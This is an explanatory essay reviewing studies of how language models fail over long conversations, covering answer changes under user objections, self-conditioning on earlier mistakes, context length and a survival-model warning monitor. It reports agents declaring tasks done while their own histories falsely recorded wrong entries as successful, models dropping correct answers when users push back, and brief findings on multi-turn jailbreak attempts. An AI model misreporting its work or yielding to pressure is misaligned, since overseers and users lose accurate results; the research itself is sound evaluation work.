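In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li and colleagues tried to measure how the conversation itself affects the risk of failure. They analysed 36,951 turns from nine models, each of which had to keep to a correct answer through up to eight objections. The 700 multiple-choice questions covered 39 subjects, from elementary school to professional exam level. The objections were eight fixed templates, such as "Are you sure?" and "I don't agree with you. Think again.", from a benchmark that Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Firm or Fickle?* In one version of the benchmark, the user repeats the same template every turn, and in the other the user goes through all eight in random order.

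The main explanatory variable in *Time-to-Inconsistency* is "semantic drift". A program converts each user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages with similar meanings point in similar directions. *Prompt-to-prompt drift* is one minus the cosine of the angle between a message and the one before it. It is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. *Context-to-prompt drift* compares the latest message with the average of all earlier ones. *Cumulative drift* adds up all the prompt-to-prompt drift so far:

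D_cum(t) = D(2) + D(3) + … + D(t)

These measures describe how much the user's script jumps around and don't use the model's replies, so a model could stray far from its original answer without changing any of them. The script draws on eight templates, so the size of a jump may mostly reflect which template followed which. If failures are common after large jumps, that may be because the new messages are more persuasive. A confident wrong suggestion puts more pressure on a model than "Are you sure?" does, whatever the size of the jump.

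Li and colleagues related drift to failure with two main kinds of statistical model. A Cox model multiplies the hazard:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at turn t, and x is a measurement such as drift. The factor exp(β) is called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that each extra unit of x doubles the risk, at turn 1 and turn 8 alike. An accelerated-failure-time (AFT) model changes the time to failure instead:

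ln(T) = βx + σε

where ε is random noise and σ sets its size. In this model exp(β) stretches or shrinks the time to failure, so with a factor of 0.5 a conversation that would have lasted six turns lasts three. The Weibull distribution that Hamilton fitted to METR's tasks gives one version of this model.

Both kinds of model gave the same direction for each effect. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompt-to-prompt drift had a hazard ratio of about 4.7 and a time factor of about 0.15, which both indicate much earlier failure. Cumulative drift had time factors between 1.4 and 2.6 across the models, which indicate later failure. Li and colleagues conclude that sudden changes are "catastrophic" while gradual drift is "genuinely protective", because language models adapt to an evolving conversation.

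### Does cumulative drift protect a conversation?

The problem with this conclusion is that cumulative drift can only grow as a conversation continues. Suppose every message differs from the one before by 0.5, and drift has no effect on failure. A conversation that fails at turn 2 ends with a cumulative drift of 0.5, while one that survives all eight turns ends with 3.5. An analyst who compared these totals would wrongly conclude that drift prolongs conversations, when longer conversations just accumulate more drift.

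Whether this error affects the results depends on when the analyst measures drift. The Cox model, as Li and colleagues specify it, avoids the error. It compares conversations at the same turn and uses only the drift up to that turn, so every conversation has had the same number of chances to accumulate it. The AFT model, which they present as a check on the Cox results, uses a single set of measurements for each conversation. If those measurements summarise the conversation up to its end, the check contains the very error it should rule out. It could even produce both headline findings at once, because

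cumulative drift = average drift per message × number of messages after the first

A conversation whose consecutive messages differ by 0.6 on average reaches a cumulative drift of 1.2 in three turns, while one with an average difference of 0.2 takes seven turns to reach the same total. Conversation length therefore falls as the average rises if the total is fixed, and rises with the total if the average is fixed. As a result, a regression on these numbers would make abrupt drift look harmful and cumulative drift look protective even if neither had any effect on the AI model.

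The Cox result has a different weakness, which also comes from conversations dropping out. Suppose half of the model's answers never change and the other half are shaky, with a 50% chance of failing after an abrupt message and a 10% chance after a mild one. Shaky answers then make up 33% of the conversations that survive an abrupt message and 47% of those that survive a mild one. If the user now sends every survivor the same abrupt message, 17% of the first group and 24% of the second fail. The group with more earlier drift fails less often only because the first abrupt message removed more of the shaky answers.

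Li and colleagues' basic Cox model includes a frailty term, which is meant to account for unobserved differences between conversations. However, each conversation can fail only once, so the data contain little information about any one conversation's frailty. Their more detailed Cox model, which lets drift affect each AI model differently, has no frailty term in its equation.

The random order of the templates is another complication. If each of the eight appears once per conversation, the ones already used determine which remain, so a conversation with high cumulative drift may have had the most disruptive messages early and have only milder ones left.

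Li and colleagues' description of their risk groups also conflicts with the claim that cumulative drift protects conversations. They define high-risk conversations as the top quarter by cumulative drift, and report that these survive for a median of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations. If cumulative drift were protective, the top quarter should have lasted longest. However, their results table gives slightly different medians for each statistical model, which suggests that they sorted conversations by each model's predicted risk instead. If so, the definition in the text is a mistake, and the groups provide no separate evidence about cumulative drift.

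The analysis therefore does not rule out reverse causation or the selective loss of shaky answers. The finding about abrupt changes is more plausible, since a new kind of objection could well make a model more likely to fail, but the design can't separate the effect of a message's abruptness from that of its content.

### Predicting failures without explaining them

A model can predict failures well even if its explanation of them is wrong. Li and colleagues tested their models on conversations they had not used for fitting. One measure was the concordance index, the share of pairs in which the model correctly predicts which conversation fails first. Guessing scores 0.5. The best AFT models scored 0.874, the basic Cox model 0.861, and a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, 0.845.

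The differences were larger on the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the predicted chance of survival and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure). Averaged over the eight rounds, it was about 0.18 for the AFT models and 0.34 for the Cox models. Always predicting a 50% chance of survival would score 0.25, which is better than the Cox average. The AFT models also scored slightly worse than 0.25 in round 4. Their low average comes mostly from the first and last rounds, and one of them scored 0.000 in round 8.

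A perfect score for such an uncertain outcome is suspicious. Observation ends at round 8, so the scoring may exclude conversations still going then as censored and count only the failures. A model that predicted failure for every conversation would then get a perfect score. Alternatively, the drift measurements may reveal how long each conversation lasted. Li and colleagues instead take the low errors in late rounds as a sign that the AFT models capture an accelerating risk.

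Li and colleagues also turned an AFT model into a warning monitor. At each turn, it calculates the chance of a failure within the next two turns, given that none has occurred so far:

1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

The monitor raises an alert when this chance exceeds a threshold. In a test on 140 conversations, it raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, with a median warning of two turns. It also raised at least one alert in 19% of the 52 that survived. A simpler rule based on a drift threshold alone caught 62% of the failures and raised false alarms in 32% of the surviving conversations.

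These percentages correspond to about 67 correct warnings and 10 false alarms. That ratio is good partly because 63% of the conversations in this test failed. If only 1% failed and the alert rates stayed the same, 10,000 conversations would produce 76 correct warnings and about 1,880 false alarms. The underlying AFT model also uses the subject, the difficulty of the question and which AI model is answering, so some of its success may come from identifying conversations that were risky from the start. Comparing it with a monitor that uses only these fixed facts and the turn number would show whether the course of the conversation improves the prediction.

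*Time-to-Inconsistency* stops at the first wrong answer, so it also leaves out any recovery. *Firm or Fickle?* continues each conversation after an error and scores every round. A correct answer in round i is worth γⁱ, where γ is below one half and the first scored round is round 0. With γ = 0.4 and four rounds, a model that is wrong only in the second round scores 1 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 1.224. A model that is right in the first two rounds and wrong in the last two scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The score rewards a later first error even when the model never recovers from it. A user who relies on the final answer would prefer the model that made one early mistake and corrected it.

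### Separating history from fixed differences

Proschan could solve the airplane puzzle because each airplane's air conditioning failed many times, which let him estimate a separate rate for each. A conversation has only one first failure, but an evaluator can run the same opening prompt many times. If the model, its settings and the user's script are identical, the runs have no fixed differences and can diverge only in the text the model produces. Any change in hazard within such a set of runs must therefore come from the turn number or the history.

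The simplest version of this design generates many separate responses to one prompt. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many responses a model has to generate before one is unsafe. If each response is independent and starts from the same context, the hazard for that prompt is constant, and any remaining variation is between prompts. Failures are rare, so most tests end before one occurs. In an example from the 2025 version of the paper, an unsafe response has a probability of one in a million and the tester can generate ten responses per prompt. The tester would then see a failure on about one prompt in 100,000. The other prompts would be censored, meaning that testing stopped before a failure. Davidov and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the number of responses, designed to hold for a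 chosen share of prompts, such as 90%.

Long conversations can also be compared with a baseline of repeated separate attempts. Someone who spends ten turns trying to get a forbidden answer makes ten attempts, and at least one of ten is more likely to succeed than a single attempt, even if nothing carries over between them. In 2025 researchers reported that multi-turn jailbreaks, attempts to get past a model's safeguards over several messages, succeed about as often as repeated single-turn attempts.

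The same caution applies to survival curves for repeated attacks. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026), a preliminary study, found "rapid degradation" in one of three models and consistent, moderate vulnerability in the other two. But a survival curve can fall steeply even if safeguards don't weaken over time. With a constant hazard of 30% per attempt, fewer than 3% of runs would survive ten attempts.

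An evaluator can also restart a run partway through. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 failed runs by software agents, continuing each one many times from successive points to see how the chance of success changed. Agents starting from the beginning solved these tasks 25% to 75% of the time, so failure was not inevitable. The runs lasted 40 to 100 steps, and the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through. In one 84-step run on Django, a web framework, the decisive step was step 9, but the agent made its first edit at step 38 and the first explicit sign of failure came at step 42. Dating the failure by that sign would place it 33 steps too late.

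Because all 47 runs failed, the chance of success had to fall to zero at some point in each, even if the hazard was constant. If a constant hazard of fatal errors were the whole explanation, a run would keep a good chance of success until a single step reduced it to zero. In the Django run, however, the point of no return came at step 40, 31 steps after the decisive step. In between, the agent seems to have been in a degraded state, where success was less likely but still possible.

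Swapping histories tests more directly whether the risk comes from the current question or from what came before it. For example, at turn 30, a conversation about tax might have a 2% hazard and one about medicine a 10% hazard. The evaluator asks the next tax question after the medical history and the next medical question after the tax history. If the medical question still fails 10% of the time, the risk probably comes from the question. If the tax question now fails 10% of the time, the risk probably comes from the history. A sudden change of subject might itself cause errors, so the evaluator also needs a control in which each question follows a different history on its own subject.

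An evaluator can remove the history entirely by resetting the context. At a chosen turn, the evaluator picks half of the surviving runs at random and continues them in a fresh context with only the information needed for the next request. If their hazard returns to its first-turn level while that of the other runs stays higher, the accumulated text was raising the hazard. The choice has to be random because, if operators reset only the conversations that already seem to be going badly, the two groups differ before the reset.

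Liu, Zheng and colleagues use a related matched design in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. They put each of nine synthetic personas through three 12-turn conversations: one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction about the model's persona, and one with no intervention. Before LLM judges scored the conversations, the researchers removed the text of the interventions so it couldn't influence the scores. The pilot has only 27 conversations, and each gets one overall score, so it can compare the interventions but can't show at which turn the risk changed.

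Editing conversation histories would better test whether cumulative drift protects a conversation. Sinha and colleagues used this method to vary a model's earlier mistakes. Here, the evaluator would write two histories of seven objections each, one that changes abruptly and one that changes gradually, with the model answering correctly throughout both. She would then send the same eighth objection many times after each history and compare the failure rates. Because the histories are equally long and no conversation drops out before the comparison, neither length nor the loss of shaky answers could explain a difference.

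## Do earlier mistakes make later ones more likely?

Suppose a model is adding up a list of expenses and writes 540 instead of 450. If it adds every later item correctly, all its later totals will be 90 too high, but it will have made only one mistake. The wrong figure may instead make it more likely to add the next item wrongly. The early mistake leads to wrong totals in both cases, but the model has become less reliable only if it makes new mistakes more often than before.

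### One mistake carried forward

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how a single error can persist while the model otherwise works correctly. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's small open-weight model, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each answer also had to include the number of records processed so far, and the model never miscounted in 8,000 answers across 20 runs. Serval then repeated the runs and, soon after step 100, added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number, and the count was still 10 too high when he checked 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

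After the tampering, an evaluator who compared each count with the true number would find an error at every step and might conclude that the hazard had jumped to 100%, while one who checked only whether the model had added one to its previous count would find no errors. As Serval says, the counter is a trivially easy task, so this demonstration can't be used to estimate how often errors persist in real work.

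Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert's actions, have long worried that one error can lead to more. For example, recordings of good drivers include little driving at the road's edge, so a car trained on them gets little guidance on how to recover if it drifts there. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, applies the same idea to LLM agents, citing 2011 work by Ross and colleagues: an early mistake changes the situations in which the agent makes its later decisions, which makes further errors more likely.

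A simple calculation shows how quickly the cost can grow. Suppose that the car has a chance ε of leaving its lane at each step and never gets back. The expected number of steps it spends out of its lane in a run of T steps is then

Σ (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ), summed from t = 1 to T

which is close to εT²/2 as long as εT is small. With ε at 0.1%, the car spends an average of 4.9 steps out of its lane in a run of 100 steps, and 18.8 in a run of 200. Doubling the length has nearly quadrupled the cost. A car that always recovered after one step would spend only 0.1 and 0.2 steps out of its lane.

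In this example, the hazard of leaving the lane is constant. All the extra loss comes from failing to recover, so a total loss that grows faster than the length of the run is not evidence that errors become more frequent. To test whether they do, an evaluator has to count new mistakes separately from the effects of earlier ones.

### Fresh mistakes in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that makes this possible. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the result. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan, because the dictionary supplied the numbers and the user chose each word.

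*Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model updates its total correctly, whether or not the previous total was right. If the true total is 30, the model's total is 40, and the next word is worth 25, then 65 is a correct step. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake so far, so it can never rise as the run goes on. It is the survival curve when the first mistake counts as failure.

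All but the two smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant hazard would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failures. Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. Models made almost no errors over long conversations when they did only one part of the task, either looking up numbers or adding pairs of them. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers the user supplied, and faster when they also had to look up each number.

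Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because the model sees its own earlier mistakes and makes more of them, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. To separate these explanations, they gave models artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and compared their accuracy at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, only the length of the conversation can lower accuracy.

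Both explanations were partly right. After an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, and their accuracy fell further as the share of past mistakes rose. Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, which each have more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the history filled with mistakes, so almost all of their decline came from the errors. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning was, if anything, stronger in larger models.

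They suggest this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way. This tendency is useful when a prompt contains a few worked examples, because the model follows their pattern. But when the history is full of wrong totals, the most likely continuation is another wrong total. Larger models are better at following patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help.

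Self-conditioning can't explain why a model makes its first mistake, because its context contains no mistakes until then. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns while its history is clean and on 10% of turns after any mistake. Averaged over all runs, its error rate climbs from 1% at turn 1 to 6.7% at turn 100. But the chance of a flawless run of n turns is still 0.99ⁿ, the memoryless formula. If one mistake ruins the task, self-conditioning has no effect on how many turns the model completes before failing, and Qwen3-32B's poor performance over 15 turns must have had another cause. Self-conditioning matters for tasks that can still succeed after a few mistakes, and where the failure people care about is worse than an ordinary mistake.

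### When models resist their own errors

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with *thinking* switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train such models to write out their reasoning before they reply. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the result. The training may weaken the models' tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each new answer less dependent on those turns.

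The researchers read the models' reasoning and found no references to the earlier answers. The models therefore seem to have avoided the effect by ignoring their old answers, not by recognising them as wrong. They could do this because every word the user had named was still in the conversation, so they could work out the total from scratch. An agent that has already edited ten files, however, has to take those edits into account in its later work.

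Written reasoning alone was not enough. Google's Gemma3 models, which had no such training, still got worse with an error-filled history even when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. Telling models to recheck their last total before each turn gave mixed results. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text used up their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

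Deleting older turns worked better. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context, and shorter windows helped more. Deletion suits the running-sum task because the model needs only the dictionary, its last total and the new word. But deletion shortens the context as well as removing old mistakes, so we can't tell from this test how much of the gain came from each.

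Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs from three benchmarks to see whether the effect occurs in realistic work. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it could no longer succeed.

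These percentages are much weaker evidence than the running sum. The researchers looked only at runs that had failed, so they don't know how often agents made the same sort of mistake and still succeeded. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the same obstacle is still there. To show that earlier mistakes caused later ones, researchers would have to restart the agent at the same point with a different history.

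### Failed attempts at the same problem

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking models do worse when the context contains a failed attempt, although the Qwen3 result suggests that they are safe from their own errors. The study tested 11 reasoning models, including two sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on, on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model solved a problem with nothing else in its context, then with one or two wrong solutions and an instruction to check each for errors before writing its own.

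The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on that set of problems, so a model might be given its own failed attempt or another model's. Cheng and colleagues used only problems on which these three had produced both correct and incorrect solutions, and sampled 16 answers per problem. The table shows some of the results on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's open-weight model family.

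| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the effect as a drop of 10% to 20%, but it varied far more than that. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, Qwen3-32B fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong draft and to 25% with two. GPT-5 and the two Gemini models never lost more than 7.5 percentage points, and that largest loss was on a set of ten problems, so it amounts to less than one problem. The researchers tested these three models only on competition mathematics problems chosen to be hard for open-weight models, so it is still unclear how a wrong draft would affect their accuracy on problems at the limit of their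 own ability.

A model given a draft also has a longer prompt and more to do than one that starts afresh, and either difference could lower its score. A draft of the same length that solved a different problem would have been a useful control. The form of the new answers is stronger evidence that the errors themselves matter. A solution to the Game of 24 can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. Cheng and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn the draft's tree into the new answer's tree. Answers written after reading a draft were closer to it than answers written without it, so the models were reusing parts of the failed approach.

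Accuracy still dropped substantially on most of the tests when the prompt said outright that the draft was wrong. Some models also did worse with drafts they had themselves judged to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B solved 52% of the 2024 AIME problems with no draft and 17.5% with a wrong one. It succeeded in only 28.5% of the attempts in which it correctly rejected the draft. Nvidia's Nemotron models, by contrast, partly recovered once they had spotted the error, and sometimes did better than with no draft.

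In one experiment the errors accumulated naturally. GPT-OSS-20B solved each problem from scratch, then received its own latest answer as a draft over several rounds. Its accuracy fell from round to round. When it instead made separate attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it found an error in a draft. Its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 41% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 19% to 21% on the 2025 ones. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts, which usually help. In another approach, the model planned a strategy before it saw the draft, then kept only the parts that seemed sound. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on a set of science questions from 34% to 58%, the same as with no draft. Both Nemotron models also recovered fully on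 these questions, while the two GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-8B stayed a few points short. On a set of coding questions, though, Qwen3-32B recovered only from 55% to 63%, compared with 76% with no draft.

The results for Qwen3 seem to conflict because the two experiments gave the model different tasks. In the running sum, the old mistakes are answers to earlier questions, and the thinking models didn't look at them. In *Contextual Drag*, the mistake is a wrong answer to the same question the model has to solve, and the prompt makes the model read it closely. Thinking seems to protect a model when it can ignore its past answers, but much less when it has to work from them. Asking for the next item on a list is closer to the running sum, while saying "that's wrong, try again" is closer to *Contextual Drag*.

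### Mistakes that also exist outside the conversation

Removing a model's past mistakes from its history works as a remedy in the running sum because the mistakes exist nowhere else. An agent's mistakes can also remain in files and databases. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that removing them only from the history can then do harm.

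Their main test used agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a venue for each day. They paused 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, then had a different model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, take over. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries (usually three) that were correct when the new model stopped. It was 50% with the history unchanged. It fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value but left the wrong one in the grid. It was 66% when they left the mistake visible and added a note that identified it and gave the right value, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

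The rewritten history and the helpful note contained the same correct value. Agents did worse with the rewritten history than with the original, but they should have done better if a visible mistake did harm simply by being in the context. An agent can also use the record of a mistake to see that something still needs repair. Agents can produce false records like the rewritten history without any tampering. In 393 of the 1,074 runs in which the original agent declared the task done, the grid had a wrong value that the agent's own history recorded as successfully entered.

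A second test also varied the agent's environment. The researchers stopped agents just after they had changed a database, then either kept the change or undid it, and set the message in the agent's history to report either success or failure. When the change had been undone, a false report of success cut the task completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the change was in place, a true report of success raised it from 38% to 49%.

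Pakhomov and colleagues' note helped, whereas the warnings in *Contextual Drag* mostly did not, probably because the note supplied the right value, as did the reminder that corrected Serval's counter. The warnings indicated only that the draft was wrong, so the model still had to find a better answer with the old one in its context. The new models were also continuing another model's work, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model is especially prone to repeat its *own* mistakes.

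### Wrong assumptions in the first two turns

In ordinary chats, the first mistake is often a guess about what the user wants. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. For example, one instruction asks for 20 minutes of songs by Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of songs by Maroon 5. In the split version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then adds the artists and their shares over the following turns. Another LLM played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

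They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and school mathematics, with 90 to 120 instructions for each kind. Every model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it all came at the start. This is a relative drop, so a model that scored 90 with the complete instruction would score about 55 with the instruction in pieces.

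Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, which could lose some detail. To check for this, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Models still scored 95% as high as they did with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, because a model could attempt an answer at every turn and received credit for its best one.

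The researchers divide the loss into *aptitude*, a model's score in its best runs, and *unreliability*, the gap between its best and worst runs. For each instruction, they measure aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. With split instructions, good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

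This division is easy to overinterpret because four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run on them scores 100 or 0. If all ten runs pass, aptitude is 100 and unreliability is 0, but if only six pass, aptitude is still 100 and unreliability rises to 100. An ordinary fall in the chance of success can therefore appear entirely as a rise in unreliability. The figures do show that the extra failures occurred mostly on instructions the model could still carry out in other runs. Something that varies between runs must have decided the result, and it may have been a wrong guess early in the conversation.

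If early guesses are to blame, much of the drop in performance should appear with just two turns. Laban and colleagues tested this by dividing 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o mini, it was 32, 45 and 56. In both models, more than half of the increase came with the second turn. The researchers caution that these instructions were more complicated than most in the study, since each had to divide into eight pieces, and this may have made the drop at two turns unusually large. Still, a two-turn conversation is far too short for a gradual loss of accuracy, and most of the tasks in the main experiment took up less than 8,000 tokens.

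Laban and colleagues' explanation fits this timing. Models tend to offer a full solution before they have all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on that solution when the missing details arrive. The reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, and their replies were a third longer on average, which left room for more assumptions. This agrees with the Qwen3 results, because here too the model has to build on its earlier answers.

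In another experiment, the user ended an unsuccessful conversation by saying that the earlier solutions were wrong and repeating all the requirements in one list. Overall scores improved but stayed below those for the same list in a fresh conversation. If the history did no harm, they should have been at least as high, because the last message would have worked as well as a fresh start and some conversations had already succeeded before that point. The earlier exchange was therefore still hurting the models' performance. Laban and colleagues advise users to put their requirements into one message and start a new chat.

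The size of the loss depends on the user as well as the model. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users never correct a model's wrong assumptions. It attributes the loss mainly to a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer, and reports that rewriting the user's messages recovers much of the lost performance. Real users might reduce the loss by objecting to a wrong guess, or increase it by changing their minds halfway through.

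Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The improvement may be smaller than the drop from 39% to 33%, because the article describes the new loss as relative to the single bulleted message, on which the older models had already lost 5%. On that basis, the older models' loss would have been about 36%.

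Training may reduce the problem further. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models can learn to close most of the gap when the only answers they train on are their own responses to complete instructions. The gains were consistent in tests on five models and two further kinds of task. The models could evidently do the tasks already, and had to learn to wait for the user to supply the details before answering.

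## Does a long context weaken a model by its length or by its content?

As a conversation goes on, the context accumulates mistakes, tokens, irrelevant or false material, and turns. These normally increase together, so if a model does worse at turn 50 than at turn 1, any of them could be the reason.

An experimenter can separate the effects of length, content and number of turns by changing one and holding the others fixed. To test length, she adds blank or meaningless text to a single prompt. To test content, she replaces part of the history with different text of the same length, spread over the same number of turns. To test the number of turns, she sends the same text once as a single message and once in pieces.

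A test of length also has to keep the amount of work fixed, because a model that must process 50 items has more chances to make a mistake than one that must process five. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) added irrelevant sentences to each item in a prompt, which raised the average item from 136 tokens to 326. Success rates changed little when the number of items stayed the same.

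### Adding length alone

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information and the question in short problems. Their main tests used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite each problem word for word. With essays as filler, Llama could still find and recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

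The content of the essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy still fell by 48 percentage points on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list, and by 7 points on school mathematics.

Du and colleagues then removed almost all of the filler's influence by masking it. When an LLM processes a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. Masking set the filler's weights to zero. The models could then use only the information and the question, as in the short version, but these were still 30,000 tokens apart.

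| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

These results help to separate two explanations. One is that attention is spread over more text. The weights have to sum to 1, so every added token competes for a share. Suppose that the relevant token scores d points higher than each of n filler tokens. Its share of the attention is then

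eᵈ / (eᵈ + n)

With d = 8, the relevant token gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens but only 9% among 30,000. This is only an illustration, because a real model calculates many sets of weights and training can increase d. The other explanation is distance, since training may include few examples in which a question depends on something 30,000 tokens earlier.

Masking rules out spread attention, so the drops in the table suggest that distance lowers accuracy. In another test, Du and colleagues put the spaces at the start of the prompt, which kept the information next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, and distance between the information and the question can't explain that. Both spread attention and distance therefore seem to lower accuracy in these small models. However, the masked results may exaggerate the effect of distance,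 because a prompt with a huge invisible gap is unlike anything in training. Llama lost 50 points on the coding task with masked filler, but only 19 with visible spaces.

The spaces hurt larger models' performance much less. With 30,000 of them, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The published figures for Anthropic's Claude are identical for two different tasks, so they are probably unreliable.

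### Long contexts in newer models

Newer models still do worse on long inputs, but most tests of them change the content along with the length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. The median loss between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points, though one model showed no loss. Most models also invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents.

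*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. For the average model, the mean score over lengths up to 1 million tokens was 24.3% lower than the mean over lengths up to 128,000. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was only 8.5% lower. The loss also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding particular items fell from 88 to 47, while it still scored 98 on learning a task from examples. If length weakened the model in general, it would have affected both. In many of these tests, though, a longer input also means a larger graph to search or more passages that resemble the right one.

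Content can matter a great deal even when length is constant. The synthetic tasks in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) are all 128,000 tokens long. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did well on several basic versions, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks got harder. The attention formula suggests one reason content can outweigh length. With d = 8, one decoy that scores as high as the relevant token takes as much attention as 2,981 filler tokens.

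A longer context can also make a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred extra tokens shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and longer additions shortened it by 50%. Adding earlier turns had a similar effect. On 30 competition mathematics problems, a long input lowered accuracy mostly on the medium and hard ones, so short tests with easy questions could miss the loss.

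### Does throwing away the history help?

If a growing history steadily weakened an agent, discarding the history should help. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You don't need long context* with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Whenever the context reached a set length, the agent summarized its work and continued in a fresh context containing only the original task and the summary. On six benchmarks, this process, called compaction, changed Opus's accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points and Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4.

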